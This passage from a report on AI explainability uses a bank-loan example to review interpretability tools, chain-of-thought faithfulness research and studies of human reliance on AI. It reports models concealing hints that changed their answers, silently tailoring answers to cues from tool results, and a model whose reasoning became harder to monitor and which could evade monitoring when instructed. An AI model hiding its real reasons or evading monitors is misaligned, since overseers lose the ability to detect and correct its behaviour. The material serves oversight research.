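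Researchers can also use formal proof to check a model's mechanism. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a circuit of three connections that closes quotation marks, in a model about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The proof covers 1,280 specified prompts. It required removing part of the model's normal machinery and replacing some attention heads with short programs, so the method is more useful for building checkable models than for checking existing ones.

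### Attribution graphs

Circuits for one behaviour at a time would leave large gaps in an overseer's understanding of a model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a method that could trace any prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), they built a "replacement model", which replaces some of the original model's components with millions of more readable units called features. Each feature tends to respond to something people can name, such as a word at the start of an acronym. An attribution graph then shows which features influenced one another and the output.

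One of their prompts introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends with "(N", which the model continues with "DAG". The graph's three main paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and then to the output.

How much of the model's behaviour do these graphs capture? There are two figures, and they measure different things:

- **The replacement model alone:** the largest one for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers had kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easy text.
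- **The graph after pruning:** a full graph can have millions of connections, so software removes the less important parts. This cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

For a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction for whatever the replacement model gets wrong, so its output matches the original model's exactly. Because the correction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models use the same steps. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues strengthened or weakened features in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph. The effects generally agreed, with some deviations.

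The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one word rather than another, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. In the acronym example, "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects which words the model attends to. In a loan file, the graph could leave out why the model attended to one clause of the contract rather than another.

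Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A developer or an investigator with enough time could use it, but the compliance officer would need someone to summarise it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular models with public weights, so AI Forge's university teams could use it to test causal claims.

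In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced another causal tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not they appear in its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures each activation's average effect on later outputs across many contexts. If an activation made refusal more likely for half of all loan applications and less likely for the rest, its average effect could be zero even though it influenced every decision.

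### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

People who ask how a network reached its answer usually assume there is one correct account. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

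The researchers first looked for parts of the network, called circuits, that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logical operation such as AND or OR. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and looking for places in the network whose activity matched the steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who had tested only one algorithm would have found excellent evidence for it.

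As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. No network had exactly one circuit reading.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and compare it to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe the world differently but predict the same results. If two accounts of the loan network both predict that it will refuse lawful loans to shipping companies, the officer can use either. But the accounts may make different predictions once a developer changes the network, so she should test the repair even if the explanation has made only correct predictions so far.

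Another reply is that the criteria were too weak. A circuit that can compute XOR by itself may not be what the full network relies on. A stricter test would also require a causal reason for leaving out the rest of the network, which should eliminate many candidates. Choosing the smallest circuit is less convincing, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different explanation, and simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments.

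The third reply is that toy networks may be a bad guide to language models. In an early test of this, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families and found that the groups sufficient for an answer need not be unique there either. Alternative groups were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. This complicates oversight, because people most want an explanation when the model's confidence is low.

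Some of the disagreement between explanations comes from sampling error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that circuits from the same model could overlap very little when the researchers drew a new sample of data. More data might reduce this error, but it would not help where several mechanisms fit equally well. Explanations also depend on the researchers' choices, such as which altered input they compare with the original.

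This is a practical problem if a bank files an explanation with its regulator. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers that situation and finds that its different circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A bank that ran ten defensible analyses could file the most flattering one. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the method in advance or by asking for all ten results.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

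Causal abstraction is the theory behind the search for places in a network that match an algorithm's steps. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if changing a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. An alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, determines which changes correspond.

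*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between a network and an algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. An overseer would then learn nothing from the claim that a network implements a particular algorithm.

Their experiments went further than the proof. The task was to name the recipient in sentences where, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the recipient. With a complicated enough map, they matched this algorithm to language models with random weights and got 100% agreement. Those models had learned nothing and couldn't do the task, so the agreement must have come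 from the map.

The natural response is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers already use linear ones, which can rotate or rescale the activations but not compute much from them. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model had finished training, as one would hope. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stored one of these variables non-linearly. But researchers have found such storage in small networks, so using only linear maps could cause them to miss a real mechanism.

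Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives an example in which a model uses the number of the subject, singular or plural, to choose the verb, while an extra neuron tracks the subject's gender but affects nothing. A map can pick a direction halfway between that neuron and the direction for number. If a tester replaces the value along this halfway direction with one from a sentence about someone of a different gender, she also shifts the value for number. The verb may then change, and she could conclude that gender controls it. Changing only the extra neuron would expose the mistake, but she would have to think of that test.

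Sutter and colleagues also point out that their proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting. The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Testing on new inputs is therefore a useful safeguard, but these should differ in more than the names, because the maps in their own experiments did well on held-out examples of the same kind. An untrained network is also a good control. If a method finds the bank's lending rule in a network with random weights, finding it in the real one is no evidence that the real one uses the rule.

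### Proving where an explanation came from

All of these tests require running the model, and most of the later ones also require access to its internals. A customer refused a loan can't run the bank's model or inspect its internals. The bank could make the decision with one model and produce a harmless explanation from another, and the customer could not tell.

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025), funded in part by DARPA, uses cryptography to prevent this. The bank first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the agreed explanation method correctly on the committed model. The customer can check this proof without seeing the private data used in the computation.

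The method is a version of LIME, which generates inputs close to the customer's, gets the model's answer for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those answers. The features with the largest weights become the explanation. The explanation depends on which inputs LIME generates, so the bank and the customer each contribute a random number to the selection to prevent the bank from choosing a set that suits it.

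Producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. One version averaged 1.17 minutes per proof, so proofs for the clerk's 480 daily files would take about nine hours on the researchers' server. That is feasible, but the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these results are not evidence that a bank could do the same for a large language model.

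A valid proof can accompany a poor explanation. Suppose LIME explains the refusal of the $15m loan by trying only loans between $13m and $17m. The network refuses them all, so the fitted sum gives the loan's size no weight, although a $10m loan would have been within the limit. Yadav and colleagues also tested a version that first looks for the nearest input with a different answer and explains the decision from there. That version should help here, but each of its proofs took nearly five minutes.

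A dishonest bank can also train a model to discriminate while giving innocuous explanations, and then commit to that model. Every proof would still be valid. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a cryptographic proof of how the bank trained the model, which their system doesn't include.

The commitment still helps an investigator. If a court later gives her access to the weights, she can confirm that they are the ones the bank committed to, then remove inputs, patch activations and try the $10m loan herself.

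## Can a language model's own account of its reasoning be relied on?

Few overseers will ever patch an activation, but all of them can read a chain of thought written in plain English. If the bank gives a loan file to a language model, the model will usually write one before it answers. It will say that the affiliate owes $40m and the new loan is $15m, so the total would be $55m, which is over the $50m limit, and the bank should refuse. This looks much like the proof an officer would get from a CLARA system.

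Many researchers take a model's account of its reasoning at face value. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought, including 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems, also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

In a logic program, the derivation produces the answer. A language model's answer can depend on its written chain of thought, because the model takes its own earlier text as input, but the answer doesn't have to depend on any particular line. It can also depend on something the model never wrote down.

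### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Using attribution graphs, researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing the 5 and carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

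The schoolbook explanation does not describe what the model did, although it is clear and anyone who follows it will get 95. However, the model gave it on request after answering, so it is a post-hoc explanation rather than a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can therefore affect it.

Anthropic compared a model's written reasoning with its internal computation. When the model had to compute the square root of 0.64, the two matched, and the internal computation included features for the square root of 64. When it had to compute the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

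Finding no trace of a calculation doesn't prove that none took place, because the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a few hours of human effort, so researchers need a less laborious method to check thousands of reasoning chains.

### Hints that change the answer

The usual test needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. The researchers count how often it does.

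For the bank, the hint could be a note in the file saying that the regional manager expects a refusal. If the model approves the loan without the note and refuses it with the note, but its chain of thought discusses only the collateral, the officer will misunderstand why the model refused.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. They arranged sample questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the order of the options.

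In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with filler. If the model gives the same answer after someone inserts a mistake in line 3, the answer probably didn't depend on line 3. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), reasoning in their experiments seemed less faithful as models became larger and more capable. One likely reason is that a more capable model can often answer without the steps.

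Those models came before "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding correct answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that when a cue changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model.

Anthropic's Yanda Chen and colleagues got less encouraging results later that year. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions about academic subjects and graduate-level science, with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so an officer shouldn't take length as a sign of candour.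 Further training that rewarded correct answers helped a little, but the gains levelled off.

### Why the rates differ so much

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer. He scored the chains in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. In the other, software accepted any chain containing key phrases, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

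| Hint | Claude's judgement | Key phrases, then panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
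| All written hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The results for the professor's opinion depended heavily on the scoring. Almost every chain counted as faithful when a mention of the professor was enough, but only about half did when the chain had to rely on the professor's view. The bank would have the same problem if a chain mentioned the manager's expectation in passing but attributed the refusal entirely to the collateral.

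Studies disagree on how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges using a hint. The rate was 39% in Chen's study, 59% in Chua and Evans's, and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that his figure is higher because his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and that DeepSeek may also have updated the model. A funder that required a faithfulness rate of, say, 80% would therefore also have to specify the hints and the scoring method.

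Comparisons within one study are more reliable. With Claude as the judge, the models Young tested ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and their size explained very little of the difference.

Chance can also distort the rates. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 20 would have switched anyway because the model was guessing. If the chain mentions the hint in 60 of the other 80 cases and in none of the 20, the true rate is 75%, but the researchers will report 60%.

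Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that shows its officer only the final answer, or saves only the final answer for an investigator, would lose most of these disclosures.

### When the cue arrives by email

In most of these tests, the hint is in the user's message, but an AI agent in a bank would get much of its information from documents and emails it retrieves with software tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters where the hint appears.

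In one scenario, the question is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue reveals the user's politics. The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue either summarized the user's views directly or gave raw material, such as emails, that the model had to infer them from. The researchers counted how often the chain of thought included a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than checking whether it mentioned the cue.

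All 15 models did worse when the cue came through a tool, and all did worse when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. But a model that rarely tailors its answers does little harm even if it never records doing so. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of all answers that were silently tailored:

silent tailoring = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those where the chain records the decision)

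If half the answers follow the cue and the chain of thought records that decision in 60% of them, the remaining 40% are silent tailoring, which is 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). On every model, silent tailoring was more common with tools than with user messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably narrow the gap. It narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four others. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models did worse with user messages. The exact rates depend on which language model does the scoring, though the main findings held with a second scoring model.

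### The case against calling it an explanation

Barez and colleagues think these failures are systematic. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is correct, its steps affect the answer, and it includes all the relevant causes. If replacing a step with its opposite doesn't change the model's answer, that step was irrelevant.

One of their examples concerns a right triangle with sides of 5 and 12. The model writes that the third side is 16, then uses the correct length of 13 to work out the perimeter, without mentioning the correction. The written steps lead to 33, but the model answers 30. Some of the work that produced the answer must have happened outside the text.

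A model's chain of thought is risky because people trust it. If a self-driving car detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, and its chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead, engineers may debug the wrong part of the system. Barez and colleagues want other evidence, such as tests that change the model's internals, before anyone relies on a chain of thought as an explanation. They don't want developers to abandon chains of thought, which often improve answers and help people communicate with a model.

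Their definition requires correct reasoning, so a model that reasoned badly and wrote down its bad reasoning exactly would count as unfaithful. Yet that chain of reasoning could be the most useful one for an overseer, because it would show her the mistake. It is better to test support and faithfulness separately.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that fails a hint test may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model computes many things in parallel, so any account in sentences has to leave some out. They tested three small models and found that many chains that failed the hint test passed a different test. For one model, in at least half of the failed chains they could examine, making the model unlearn a step changed its answer.

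They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the chain. The manager's note might lead the model to write at length about weak collateral, which might then lead it to refuse the loan. The text would have helped cause the refusal, but the officer still wouldn't know about the note. That is a serious omission if she wants to know whether the manager influenced the decision.

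Another of their arguments is weaker. When they generated 16 chains per question, the chance that at least one would mention a professor's hint rose to nearly 90% for one model, and they took this as a sign that the chains were incomplete. But if each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. An officer normally reads one chain. With two other kinds of hint, generating more chains made little difference.

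### When the steps have to be written down

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, defends chains of thought on different grounds, treating the text as a scratchpad. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything, so it doesn't need to mention it. If using a hint takes several steps, the model will usually need to write them down, where a reader can see them.

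To test this, METR (2025), in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, gave three models maths problems they couldn't solve, along with clues of varying difficulty. In one clue, two people discuss a brainteaser by email. A donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and leaves 8, so the piece was originally 11 inches long. One of the people writes that adding 4 gives the "target answer", which is therefore 15. The answers were numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so a model was unlikely to guess correctly.

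METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written steps to use the clue. Only three had a chain that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and METR thought it might have misclassified even those. A second model, which read the chains without seeing the clues, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't.

These are impressive results, but METR's standard is looser than Chen's. A model would pass if it wrote that it had seen the numbers in a dream and then showed the calculation. An officer could follow the arithmetic but would have a false idea of where the numbers came from. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, because they often ignored the clues otherwise.

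Newer models show a similar pattern. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions. With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it gave that answer with no hint, by 3 to 38 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had the largest difference. With hints that required a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points. The study is a small, informal replication of work by Scott Emmons and colleagues on Google's Gemini models.

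Dhoot also found that which tasks require written steps depends on the model. Most of the models needed to write out steps to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they could therefore do more of their reasoning without writing it down. So far, even when the models could have worked out a hint silently, they left it out of the text less than 30% of the time.

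### Useful, but for how long?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues argue that developers should check chains of thought for misbehaviour, because hard tasks often require written steps and current models tend to write their reasoning down even when they don't need to. They call this opportunity fragile because changes in training or design could remove it. If developers reward only correct answers, the text could drift into shorthand that people can't read. If they also reward text that looks good, models could learn to write acceptable reasons without changing how they behave. Future models might also do most of their reasoning without any text.

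If a funder scores chains of thought on how satisfying they are, and teams train their models to score well, the chains may become more pleasant to read but less informative. It would be safer to use the scores only for testing.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The model's system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to in tests.

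OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning it more reliably behaves as OpenAI intends. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But a model that behaves better can still be harder to oversee. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 20 of 10,000 tasks and an overseer can detect 18 of those cases from its text, while a new model misbehaves in 10 and the overseer can detect 5. Misbehaviour has halved, but the number of undetected cases has risen from two to five.

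The two findings may also be connected. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, a less revealing chain would produce fewer flags with no change in behaviour. The overview doesn't say how much the system relied on the chain. OpenAI still monitors Astra's chains of thought and says it wants to keep them useful, but it also calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading those chains.

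### What the argument is about

Barez and colleagues ask whether a chain of thought accurately accounts for a decision, while METR asks whether it contains enough information to detect a certain kind of behaviour. A chain of thought can contain enough information for detection without being an accurate account. METR's detector caught about 99% of runs even with the simplest clues, which the models often did not mention.

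They disagree more about which reasoning matters most. METR is mainly concerned with complex behaviour such as planning sabotage, which would probably be easier for a model if it wrote out its steps. If the danger to the bank is an agent that arranges an elaborate fraud over 400 steps, reading its chains of thought is well worth the effort.

A compliance officer usually has a simpler concern, such as whether the manager's note, the letterhead or the owner's nationality affected the decision. A model can use any of these without writing out its reasoning, so they resemble the simple hints that chains of thought most often leave out. METR's detector may also be less helpful here, because it had to distinguish between solving a very hard problem and being given the answer, whereas a loan refusal based on nationality can look just like one based on collateral.

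### Proofs written after the answer

An officer who can't rely on the text as a record can still check whether it is a good argument. A language model can translate it into logic, and a prover (software that finds or checks proofs) can test whether the conclusion follows. VeriCoT, which Yu Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for each step in a chain of thought. It also identifies the premises each step relies on, so a person can check whether those premises come from the file or from the model's general knowledge.

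Ordinary explanations often fail a formal check of their logic because they leave out premises that seem too obvious to state. In 2024, Xin Quan and colleagues had GPT-4 translate explanations from three standard datasets into formal logic for a theorem prover to check. At first, 36% passed on the easiest dataset and 2% on the hardest. After GPT-4 revised the failed explanations using the prover's feedback, those shares rose to 84% and 37%.

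These revisions improved the arguments, but a valid proof written afterwards isn't a record of how the model reached its answer. If the bank keeps only the version that passed, it also loses the original chain, which might have mentioned the manager's note.

In LINC, a 2023 system by Theo Olausson and colleagues, a language model first translates the problem into logic, and a prover then works out the answer. On one set of logic problems, a model with 15.5 billion parameters scored 10 percentage points higher using LINC than the much larger GPT-4 did using a chain of thought. Because the answer comes from the prover, the proof shows how LINC reached it, but not how the language model chose the translation.

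For many decisions, a proof written after the model has answered is enough. If the proof shows that Regulation W forbids a loan and the loan officer has checked its premises, she can refuse the loan whatever the model's reasons were. She needs to know how the model reached its answer if she has to correct the model or decide whether to trust it with the next thousand files.

She also needs to know when the rules leave the bank a choice. Suppose two affiliates each owe the bank $40m and each ask for another $8m. Both loans would be within the limit, so the bank may make them but doesn't have to. If the model approves one and refuses the other, a prover can show that Regulation W permits both decisions, but it could do so even if the model had chosen by the owners' nationality.

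Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the US law against credit discrimination, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe the factors it considered. A valid argument constructed later doesn't meet that standard unless it is also the real reason. To check whether the stated reason is the real one, the bank could rerun the file several times with a different nationality for the owner.

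## Do explanations make people better overseers?

An officer who reads the real reason for a refusal can still make the wrong decision. A good overseer accepts the system's correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Ideally, the person and the system together also do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

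In this invented example, a system recommends whether to approve each of 100 loans and is right about 80. The loan officer would get 75 right by herself.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct outputs she accepts | 68 | 74 |
| Correct outputs she rejects (under-reliance) | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong outputs she accepts (over-reliance) | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs she rejects | 10 | 4 |
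| Agreement with the system | 78 | 90 |
| Right decisions | 78 | 78 |

The explanation makes her agree with the system more often, but it causes as many mistakes as it prevents. Whether or not she sees it, she makes fewer mistakes with the system's help than she would alone, but more than the system would make by itself. If the six new mistakes are unlawful loans and the six she avoids are delays to lawful ones, the explanation has done harm.

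Counting accepted and rejected outputs also has problems. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so relying on the advice was "appropriate" in only one case, although nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether people rely on the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right. They also point out that someone who knows when to reject an answer may not find a better one, so a study should measure the final decisions too.

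### Reading a language model's reasoning

An overseer is especially useful when she knows something the system doesn't, such as a repayment that hasn't reached the bank's records. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this situation with 752 people recruited online, who played hiring managers. Each judged 20 candidates from ratings of their education and experience, then another 20 with an added personality rating, which counted most towards the right answer.

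The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was not given the personality rating, and the researchers told participants this. Participants decided on their own, saw the AI's recommendation, and then decided again. Some also saw a brief or extensive version of the AI's reasoning.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the extra rating | Agreement with it | Accuracy gained from it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
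| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often, even when they knew something important that it didn't. The extra rating also improved their accuracy by two or three points less than it did for people who didn't see the reasoning. The reduction caused by the reasoning may be smaller than that, because reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 cases, which left less room for improvement in the second 20.

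Sometimes the overseer can't check the answer at all. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed five groups of 25 high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The third column below can be calculated from the other two because half the answers were wrong.

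| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Explanation of why it is right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The figures don't clearly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning judged just as accurately, and the difference between accepting 55% and 47% of the wrong answers is only about eight judgements per group, which could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that nobody did very well, since guessing would have given 50%.

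People may judge a model's reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model depended mostly on whether they agreed with its output, even when its reasoning was flawed. Those who agreed more also noticed fewer errors.

Sources look more promising than explanations. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas verifiable sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. But the officer has to open the source, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people in such studies actively inspect the evidence. Earlier research reviewed in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support a claim. A link to the ownership filing could therefore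 reassure an officer who never clicks on it.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes how 77 people behaved on three tasks when researchers planted plausible misinformation in a language model's answers. People who resisted the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently once they had checked the answer. Those who over-relied kept going back to the model. This doesn't show that making officers read the file first would help, because careful people may simply be more likely both to read the task closely and to resist misinformation.

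### Pooling the results

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to conduct a meta-analysis, finding and combining the results of experiments from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' average performance by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

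Experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. This is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but an explanation could produce such a gain just by making people agree with an AI that is better than they are. If the system in the invented example were right about 90 loans instead of 80, and the officer accepted the same shares of right and wrong outputs, the explanation would raise her accuracy from 81.5% to about 85%, even though she would still accept 80% of the wrong outputs.

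Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. The agents could have misread some papers, since the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, conducted a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. They found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, compared with either people alone or the better of people alone and AI alone. They suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations. That seems premature, because an average over many kinds of explanation can hide one that works, and they acknowledge having too few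 studies to detect interactions that might reveal it.

The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. One experiment in the 2024 analysis used the same design for two tasks on which the AI was 73% accurate:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. This is a problem for oversight, because a person who is worse than the system at the task may still have to supervise it. An explanation won't necessarily give her the knowledge she lacks.

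### Earlier experiments with simpler models

Before 2020, several studies seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in them was usually much more accurate than the people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test.

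On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were 89% accurate. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI made no significant difference (88%). Explanations written by a person did not help significantly either.

Explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer made people about five points more accurate when that answer was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the AI less. The models were small by today's standards, but it would still be good for a funder to require the same comparison. An explanation of why the network classifies a borrower as an affiliate should help the officer more than just showing her the 0.90.

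Seeing how a model works can also make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which had either two or eight features.

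People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The results here went against the expectation of IHMC's psychologists that a better mental model would lead to better performance.

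The likely reason is information overload. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better in an experiment where they first estimated the prices themselves. A bank could do both cheaply, by flagging unusual files and asking the officer for her view before showing her the system's.

### When checking is cheap

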